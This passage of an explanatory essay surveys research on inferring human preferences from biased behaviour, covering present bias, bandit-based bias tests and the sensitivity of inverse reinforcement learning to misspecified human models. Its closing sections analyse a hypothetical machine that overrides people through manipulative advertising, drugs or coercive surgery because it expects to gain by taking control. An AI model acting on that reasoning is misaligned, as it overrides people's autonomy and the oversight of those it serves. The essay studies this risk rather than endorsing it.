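But the method also assumes expected utility theory, which is itself an account of how people decide. People who follow Allais's pattern do not seem to treat equal increases in probability equally. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula gives the first ticket a weight of 0.055, and the second adds only 0.026. Suppose someone works half as hard for the second ticket as for the first. An experimenter who assumes this person values the two tickets equally will record a bias, while one who thinks the person wants the second ticket less will record none.

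Even if the experimenter is right about the tickets, they learn only how the person pursues tickets. The person's planner could produce sensible choices about lottery tickets and still produce four evenings of television out of five, regardless of what the person wants at home. A simplicity prior favors a planner that uses one rule for both, but that planner may be wrong, since someone can be patient about tickets and impatient about exercise.

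### Asking a week ahead

An observer who cannot pay the television viewer could ask them to choose in advance. For the present-biased viewer, exercise costs 2.5 at the time and brings 3 later. A week ahead, the cost and the benefit are both in the future, so the viewer multiplies both by 0.371. Exercise then seems better than television by 0.371 × (3 − 2.5) = 0.19, and the viewer chooses it with probability

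1 / (1 + exp(−0.19)) = 0.55

On the evening itself, the present-biased viewer chooses exercise only 20% of the time. The viewer who prefers television chooses exercise 20% of the time both in advance and on the evening. Out of 20 advance choices, the present-biased viewer would pick exercise about 11 times and the television lover about 4 times, so a short questionnaire can distinguish them, which a thousand evenings of observation could not do. The questionnaire does not distinguish the television lover from the contrary viewer, who does the opposite of what they want however far ahead they choose.

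Real people show a similar pattern. Columbia University's lecture slides *Time Preferences* describe thirsty people who could have some juice or wait five minutes for twice as much. When the smaller drink came immediately, 60% chose it. When both drinks were delayed by another 20 minutes, 30% did. The slides note that tastes can change for ordinary reasons, as when someone who has just eaten a salad wants a burger today and a salad next week. But such changes should go in both directions, and the changes in the juice choices mostly went in one. *Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) documents reversals both when people compare near and distant rewards on one occasion and when they return to a choice later.

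Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, examine experiments in which people choose in advance and choose again after learning something new. Showing that anyone in these experiments was inconsistent is harder than it looks. Their main result is that if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that people like options less the further these are from their favourite, the experimenter can reject time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one.

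A version of the television example shows why. Suppose the viewer has plenty of energy one evening in five, when exercise is worth 5 more to them than television, and is tired on the other four, when it is worth 1 less. A week ahead they do not know which kind of evening it will be. On average exercise is worth

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

more than television, so they plan to exercise. When the time comes, they stay in on four evenings out of five. This viewer has no present bias and has made no mistake. The explanation would fail only if they preferred television every single evening, because exercise cannot be better on average if it is never better. Strack and Taubinsky note that people rarely reverse themselves so completely, which means that these experiments depend on stronger assumptions than researchers may have realised.

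They also show that researchers can identify time inconsistency in settings where preferences can be "priced out". For instance, the viewer might say each time how much money would make up for not getting their preferred option. Only the consistent viewer's prices on the evenings themselves would average out to the price they named a week ahead, unlike the present-biased viewer's. But this works only if money is worth as much to the viewer on a tired Tuesday as on the Sunday before, so the experimenter again relies on knowing the value of a reward.

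Even if the prices show that the viewer is present-biased, the designer still has to decide which choice was the mistake. If the advance choice reflects what the viewer wants, each evening on the sofa leaves them 0.5 worse off. If the choice on the evening reflects what they want, the mistake was planning an outing they would not enjoy enough to justify the effort. Both accounts predict the same figures, 55% and 20%.

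### Making someone fail on purpose

An experimenter can also interfere with what happens to people and watch how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents theorems about when this reveals a bias. The user in the paper faces a bandit problem, which means choosing repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. The user has a probability distribution for each option's success rate. In each round, they draw a random value from each distribution and pick the option with the highest draw, which is called Thompson sampling. A biased user sometimes mistakes a success for a failure or the reverse, and an unbiased user never does. The observer sees which options the user picks, but not the outcomes.

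In the simplest kind of bias, a success registers as a success with probability u, and a failure registers as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

A user with u = 0.9 and v = 0.3 perceives true success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 as 0.78 and 0.54, so the better option still looks better, but by a smaller margin. By Theorem 4.3, this user behaves exactly like an unbiased user facing true rates of 0.78 and 0.54. Both register successes equally often, so if they start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, any given sequence of choices is equally likely for both. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, trained classifiers could tell the two apart only half the time, no better than guessing.

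The equivalence does more harm when the bias reverses the ranking of the options. One bias that Biechy and colleagues simulated, with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, would make the same two options look like 0.40 and 0.60. The user would come to favour the worse option, and an observer who saw only their choices could not tell that it was worse.

Interference helps against confirmation bias, where people overlook evidence that contradicts what they expect. In the model, successes always register. If the user expects an option to succeed at rate e, a failure registers as a failure with probability at most

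C(1 − e)^p, where p > 1

so the more confident they are, the fewer failures they notice. Such a user can get stuck on a poor option for good. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, biased users accumulated 17 times the regret of unbiased ones.

Theorem 5.2 uses this stubbornness as a test. The observer makes the user choose a favoured option many times in a row, ensures that it fails each time, and then sees whether they choose it again. In the main simulation, users began as if they had seen the option succeed five times and fail once, an expected success rate of 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects a success rate of 5/22, or 23%, and usually tries something else. A biased user who has read every failure as a success expects 21/22, or 95%, and chooses the option again. About 16 rounds were enough to identify users correctly 95% of the time, although the theorem's guarantee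 required 260. A gentler version, which let users choose freely and made the option fail only when they picked it, took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced about 10 failures instead of 16.

These figures are for a very severe bias. Here C = 0.01 and p = 2, so the biased user misreads more than 99% of failures. With C = 4, the user would at first misread about 89%, and the test with this milder bias did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds.

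The test can also completely fail to detect a fixed bias. If v = 0, the biased user recognises every failure, so forced failures affect them exactly as they affect the matching unbiased user, and the test cannot distinguish the two. If v = 0.3, the biased user would mistake about three in ten forced failures for successes, while the unbiased user would mistake none, so their behaviour would differ. Biechy and colleagues do not establish how quickly an observer could detect this difference, or whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

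The theorems assume a good deal about the user:

- They want successes and nothing else, so no option appeals to them for its own sake.
- They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose by Thompson sampling.
- Biased and unbiased users start with the same beliefs.
- They treat a forced failure as an ordinary outcome and never suspect interference.
- Any bias has the form the model gives it and does not change over time.
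- For Theorem 5.2, they are already confident in the option that the observer tests.

The assumption that users want only successes matters most for separating preferences from mistakes. A football fan who keeps going to matches after 16 defeats probably knows how badly the team is doing. The test would classify this fan as biased, but they may just love the club. The theorems also assume that each outcome has an objective value independent of how the user experiences it. That is reasonable for a medicine that works or doesn't, but if the television viewer looks back on a dull evening as a pleasant one, it is not obvious that they have misperceived anything.

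Biechy and colleagues do not propose using the test as it stands. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, that designers should never fabricate outcomes, and that identifying a bias does not show that correcting it would make the person better off.

### Watching someone who is still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice, so an observer might wait until a person has learned what suits them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (May 2026) found that what an observer could infer in this case depends on which kind of learner the observer assumes.

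One kind is a no-regret learner, whose average regret per round falls towards zero. The observer can find this person's best action by guessing in each round that it is whatever they did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total regret from acting on these guesses exceeds the learner's own total regret by at most 1. But the observer may learn nothing about the other actions. Suppose someone chooses television every evening over exercise and reading. They may value television at 1 and the other two at 0, or value all three at ⅓. Either way, they behave the same and have no regret. If the television breaks, an assistant will not know whether to suggest a book or call a repairer.

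The other kind is a Boltzmann learner, who favours better actions but keeps trying worse ones, and whose estimates of the rewards approach the true values. The observer can estimate each action's reward from the logarithm of its share of the choices, much like the estimate Rawat and Rust use to show how a model can fit anyone. If the learner keeps trying every action and their estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

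This person's choices reveal more than the perfect chooser's because the observer has assumed that the person chooses worse options less often, in proportion to how bad they are. An observer using this method would again conclude that the present-biased viewer loves television. In the model, learners end up knowing the true rewards by definition, so an observer who uses it must treat any lasting habit as a preference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model does not capture people's bounded rationality, since a perfect Boltzmann learner would have to estimate every reward exactly.

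### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its choices in new circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI system that always picks the action it expects to be best. Its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer sees the system's decisions, the circumstances in which it makes them and the outcomes it is trying to achieve.

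In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose health also depends on blood pressure. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the disease that agree on everything the observer has seen. Working through them gives these recovery rates:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
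|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI will prescribe B to the new patients if it believes the first model, and A if it believes the second. In either case, it has prescribed B to the original patients and knows how well each treatment works for them.

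Sometimes the observer can rule out a decision, especially if the new circumstances were common in the original data. But if the AI knows only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. The observer also cannot tell from behaviour whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group, because any behaviour is compatible with that belief.

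All this assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI has a different goal, and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the outcomes in the data, the data place no limits on which treatment the AI prefers for the new patients. Their paper is about AI systems, but the same difficulty would affect an experimenter who had learned a person's planner from choices about lottery tickets. The planner includes the person's beliefs, and two sets of beliefs that lead to the same choices in the laboratory may lead to different choices at home.

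### What Alice wants from a poker game

Another way to distinguish between such explanations is to examine the process that produces the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example. Alice has a full house, three kings and two tens, and only one of the 990 pairs of hidden cards that her opponent Bob could hold would beat her. Judging by the cards alone, she is almost certain to win, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and they compare hands.

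She may want Bob's money. She may also want Bob, and hope to put him in a good mood by losing to him. Either motive could lead her to call, depending on how she estimates her chances:

| | How she estimates her chance of winning | When she calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | From the cards | When the chance is above 50% |
| Alice wants Bob | From Bob's confidence | When the chance is below 50% |

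Her action is the same in both cases, but anyone who could read the procedure in her head would know which motive she had. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns what an observer can infer from a policy, and here two different procedures produce the same policy.

Alice's friends could learn what she wants without looking inside her head, by seeing how she responds when Bob flirts with her or what she does if she glimpses his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that these observations help only because her friends already assume she is a normal human being. One can describe an agent that wants love but behaves in every situation exactly like a person who wants money. People dismiss this possibility because it does not fit their idea of a human, and the theorem implies that they did not get that idea from behaviour alone.

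Reading the procedure also runs into what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols inside a system get their meaning. The table labels a quantity "her chance of winning", but a brain contains no labels. Suppose the quantity in the second row is really Bob's chance of winning. Alice then calls when she thinks Bob will probably lose, so she wants the money after all. The procedure is the same, but an outsider's reinterpretation of one number has reversed the goal attributed to her. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could help to some extent, by showing how the brain handles particular concepts.

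If brain scans became good enough, they could supply evidence that behaviour cannot. Armstrong thinks neuroscience could show, for example, that people mean it when they say they regard anchoring as a bias. That would answer the worry that the television viewer complains about their habit only to seem health-conscious. He admits that, for now, this mostly belongs with "science fiction superpowers".

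A commenter on his post argued that even a perfect scan would leave choices to make. Armstrong wants to find preferences in the comparisons people make in their heads. But someone who thinks about a friend's wishes has a model of the friend in their head that includes the friend's comparisons, and a designer needs a rule for leaving those out. The designer must also decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong said he did not count reflexes as values, though he did count people's attitudes towards them. If a scan showed that the television viewer reaches for the remote control by reflex, Armstrong would want to know how they feel about doing so. A designer who thought reflexes expressed values would count the reaching itself as evidence that they want to watch.

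## What happens when an assumption is wrong

Evidence cannot replace every assumption about how people decide, so a method that infers preferences will usually make some false assumptions. Such a method is misspecified, meaning that the true human decision process lies outside the models it considers. A designer might tolerate misspecification if the resulting errors were small.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe three things besides biases that a method can get wrong about a person: what they can do, what they know and what they are planning. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a method that assumes they knew may infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a method that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password wants to reset it.

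Mistakes about plans can be hard to detect. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but it scores worse if it gets the details wrong on two days. A researcher choosing by accuracy would then keep the first model, and an assistant that used it would find the person more boring work.

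Steinhardt and Evans also simulated someone with nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work has a utility of −1, and finishing brings a reward, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but the simulated person discounts the future hyperbolically and finishes on the last day. Two methods were used to infer the size of the reward from this behaviour. After six days of waiting, the method that assumed optimal choice with random errors gave a very high probability that the person did not care about the task. When the person finished it, the estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because under that assumption the whole sequence could only be explained as very random behaviour. The method that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that the person did not care. The first method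 was therefore most wrong just before the deadline, when a reminder would have been most useful.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the harm from such errors across many biases. They simulated people because they could not know a real person's reward function. If they had asked someone to describe it, they would have had to guess which biases had affected the answer.

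They started from value iteration, the calculation on which Shah and colleagues modelled their network, and changed one part of it at a time. Heavier discounting of later rewards produces a short-sighted person, for example, and changing the probabilities produces an optimist. They created eight kinds of imperfect chooser in this way, including the Boltzmann-rational one, and placed them in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. A program watched up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function. Its score was the log loss:

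log loss = −ln P(true reward function)

Lower scores are better. A program with no data would give each of the 64 reward functions a probability of 1/64 and score ln 64, or 4.16.

When the program treated biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, ten evenings of the television viewer's choices led the Boltzmann model to favour television by about 4,000 to 1. If the viewer is really present-biased, an assistant that began with even odds would have been more accurate without those observations.

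The program could avoid this with an imperfect model. In many cases it did much better than the noise model when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting in someone who ignored everything beyond a few steps.

Chan and colleagues' most surprising result is that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one, if the program knows the bias. This was true of seven of the eight kinds at some strength. (The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which distorts how large gains and losses seem.) They found the same effect with a simulated driver merging into traffic, who had one of four possible reward functions. The last column below converts the published log loss into a typical probability:

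| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under every reward function, so watching that driver did not move the program from its initial 25%. The more short-sighted drivers also merged unless they cared a great deal about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. This behaviour is informative only to an observer who already knows that the driver is short-sighted, and here the researchers supplied that knowledge.

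A designer who does not know the bias can keep the Boltzmann model and estimate b. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tried this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using simulated people in grids of coloured squares. They assigned each person four known reward functions and fitted b to the person's feedback. They then used that b to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. They scaled regret so that 0 means acting on the inferred reward function is as good as acting on the true one, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random.

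For people who were both short-sighted and prone to judge an experience by its most intense moment, regret was 0.37 with the usual b = 1, 0.11 with the fitted b and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Fitting b did not help with optimists. When the optimism was very strong, every candidate reward function explained the behaviour about equally badly.

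Ghosal and colleagues found that it is much worse to overestimate b than to underestimate it. Suppose someone picks an option worth L less to them than the best one. Under their true reward function, the Boltzmann model gives that choice a probability of at most

exp(−b × L)

With L = 1, this is 37% if b is 1 and 0.005% if b is 10, so a single slip can almost rule out the truth. For the television viewer's same ten evenings, raising b from 1 to 2 raises the odds in favour of television from about 4,000 to 1 to about 17 million to 1. With b = 0.1, the odds are only 2.3 to 1, so the assistant still favours the wrong answer but is unsure enough to ask. Chan and colleagues set b to 10 in their noise model, which may partly explain why it did so badly.

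The case for underestimating b is weaker on one point, because a proof by Ghosal and colleagues leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. They state that if a person never errs, the true reward function fits best whatever b a method assumes. But with two options, a reward function that exaggerates the advantage of the chosen one fits even better than the true one. In their simulations, a low b made the inferred rewards less accurate, but acting on those rewards worked about as well.

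They also tested seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. They made the demonstrations difficult by giving people slippery controls. Fitting b improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost optimally. Fitting b helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request.

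The study was small and measured how well people pursued points that someone else had assigned. As with lottery tickets, someone may pursue such points efficiently and still be present-biased at home. An assistant that used their high b from the study to interpret how they spend their evenings would infer with even more confidence that they love television.

### Why two theorems seem to disagree

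Two papers from December 2022 tried to work out mathematically how much misspecification matters. One seems to show that almost no misspecification is safe, and the other seems to show that the resulting errors stay in proportion to the size of the misspecification.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count an assumption as safe only if, with unlimited data, the inferred reward function has exactly the same best policies as the true one. By this standard, a method that assumes perfect optimality is unsafe under any misspecification. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality is safe under many misspecifications, because it only requires the person to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This condition holds for a television lover whose lapses follow some odd pattern, but not for the present-biased viewer, who most often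 makes the worse choice.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong assumption about what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount rate surprising, because researchers often choose that rate somewhat arbitrarily. They expected a nearly correct rate to give similar best policies, but left this for later work. They returned to sensitivity in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

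Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure how far the inferred reward function is from the true one. Their hopeful result, Theorem 3, is

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between what the person does and what the model says someone with their reward function would do. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes some action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The condition can fail even in simple cases. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between.

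The present-biased viewer shows how both papers can be right. Suppose a designer knows that exercise costs the viewer 2.5 now, and infers the later benefit from the habit of watching television on 80% of evenings. The answer depends on how much the designer thinks the viewer discounts that benefit:

| Assumed multiplier | Inferred later benefit | Value of exercise minus TV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 1.11 | −1.39 |
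| 0.6 | 1.86 | −0.64 |
| 0.45 | 2.47 | −0.03 |
| 0.4 | 2.78 | +0.28 |
| 0.371 (the truth) | 3.00 | +0.50 |

As the assumption improves, the inferred value moves steadily towards the truth, as Hong and colleagues would expect. But the inferred preference changes direction when the multiplier is about 0.445. For a viewer who preferred exercise by only 0.01, a much smaller error would reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate require the kind of guarantee that holds for every possible viewer, and no error in the multiplier is small enough to meet it. However, their standard does not take into account that a reversal matters little when the two options are almost equally good.

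A bound can also be too loose to help. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error) / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

With five actions, rewards up to 3, a true factor of 0.98 and an assumed factor of 0.97, the bound comes to 500. In the paper's own grids, the unknown reward lay between 1 and 4, so the squared error in estimating it could not exceed 9. The simulated errors were much smaller than the bound allows.

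Their pessimistic result, Theorem 2, covers people who fail the condition. When actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the method still gets their reward function badly wrong. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and really prefers low numbers, but is also strangely drawn to a narrow range next to 1. If the range is narrow enough, they choose from it less than once in a thousand times, so the model describes them almost perfectly. But if the method's only data is a choice from that range, it infers that they strongly prefer high numbers. Hong and colleagues reasonably call this contrived, since the quirk has to coincide with the data.

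In practice, nobody can calculate D from behaviour alone, because it compares a person's behaviour with the model's prediction for someone with that person's true reward function, which is what the method is meant to find. Every row in the table fits the viewer's habit perfectly. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model would identify a unique reward function. They warn that someone who relied on the bound when its conditions failed could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

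Their test with real people avoided this problem because the researchers knew the goal. Ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad, and a program had to infer where the pad was. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, and as they mixed more of it into the model of how people fly, the program's estimates of the pad's position improved. This supports the idea that better models of people give better estimates of what they want, but a designer who does not know the goal has no similar way to tell whether a model is improving.

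The more recent experiments on human feedback do not establish how large the errors are in practice. Horter and colleagues (2026) showed that a single b can do great damage, but on labels they had constructed. Dandekar and colleagues (2025) used real people but did not measure the error in an inferred reward function.

### When a machine gains by taking over

The harm from a wrong reward function also depends on what a machine may do with it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can override people and explain why it would do so. The machine chooses people's new goal, and its means could range from manipulative advertising to drugs or coercive brain surgery.

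Suppose the machine has the person's correct reward function, R, and maximises it. Anyone who is less than fully rational gets less value under R when left alone than when made to pursue R perfectly, so the machine will take control. Over 100 evenings, the present-biased viewer exercises 20 times and gains 20 × 0.5 = 10. A machine that made them exercise every evening would raise this to 50.

Being rational does not fully protect a person either. Let ε be a small probability that overriding someone really changes what they want. The machine can look for a new goal that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose ε is 1%, the person would achieve 100 if left alone, and the override would let them achieve 1,000 by the new goal and 95 by the old one. The machine then expects

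0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 95 = 104

which is better than 100. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a very small probability.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose to define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret. But this definition measures people against perfect rationality, so a machine that declines to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". A designer could add a value for making one's own decisions, but would then have to decide how large it is. If it were more than 0.4 an evening for the viewer, the machine would no longer gain by forcing them to exercise.

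The more error a machine attributes to someone, the more it expects to gain by taking over. This complicates the advice to underestimate b. Suppose a machine treats the viewer as a television lover and their 20 evenings of exercise as random lapses. With b = 1, the viewer loses 1.39 in reward per lapse, or 28 in total. With b = 0.1, the same habit implies a loss of 13.9 per lapse, or 277 in total. If stopping the viewer from exercising would cause annoyance equivalent to a loss of 50, the first machine leaves them alone and the second one intervenes. A low b makes a machine more cautious about what people want, but if the machine places no limit on the size of rewards, a low b can also make people seem badly in need of managing.

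### Which mistake is worse

A machine can treat a real preference as a mistake, or treat a mistake as a real preference. For the television viewer, the total value over 100 evenings would be:

| | Left alone | Television every evening | Exercise every evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer is present-biased, and television is a mistake | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| The viewer really prefers television | 111 | 139 | 0 |

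If the machine wrongly forces a television lover to exercise, they lose 111 compared with being left alone. If it correctly forces a present-biased viewer to exercise, they gain 40. The machine should therefore be more than about 73% sure that the viewer is present-biased before it intervenes, even if the viewer does not mind losing control. The imbalance is larger in the earlier coin-flip example, where wrongly overruling a fear of losses leaves the person 57.5 worse off, while wrongly respecting it leaves them 5 worse off.

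Treating a preference as a mistake is usually easier to notice than treating a mistake as a preference. If the machine cancels a television lover's subscription, they will probably complain that evening. But the complaint, like the viewer's refusal to go to the gym, helps only if the machine gives it enough weight.

People rarely complain when a system treats their mistakes as preferences. The present-biased viewer accepts each new series the assistant recommends, so the assistant's predictions keep coming true and it grows more confident. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker called Bob who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or assumes he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour in many experiments. Steinhardt and Evans think people reject that theory because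 of what they know about addiction, and that this knowledge is hard to turn into a formal assumption. Bob may not object until he is ill, when it is too late to undo much of the damage.

How easily someone can undo either error depends largely on what the machine did. A needless reminder about the gym briefly irritates a television lover, who can turn the reminders off, but brain surgery is harder to reverse. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that an assistant should at least not promote Bob's smoking, for instance by offering him cigarettes at random moments. If he does value smoking, he can still buy his own.
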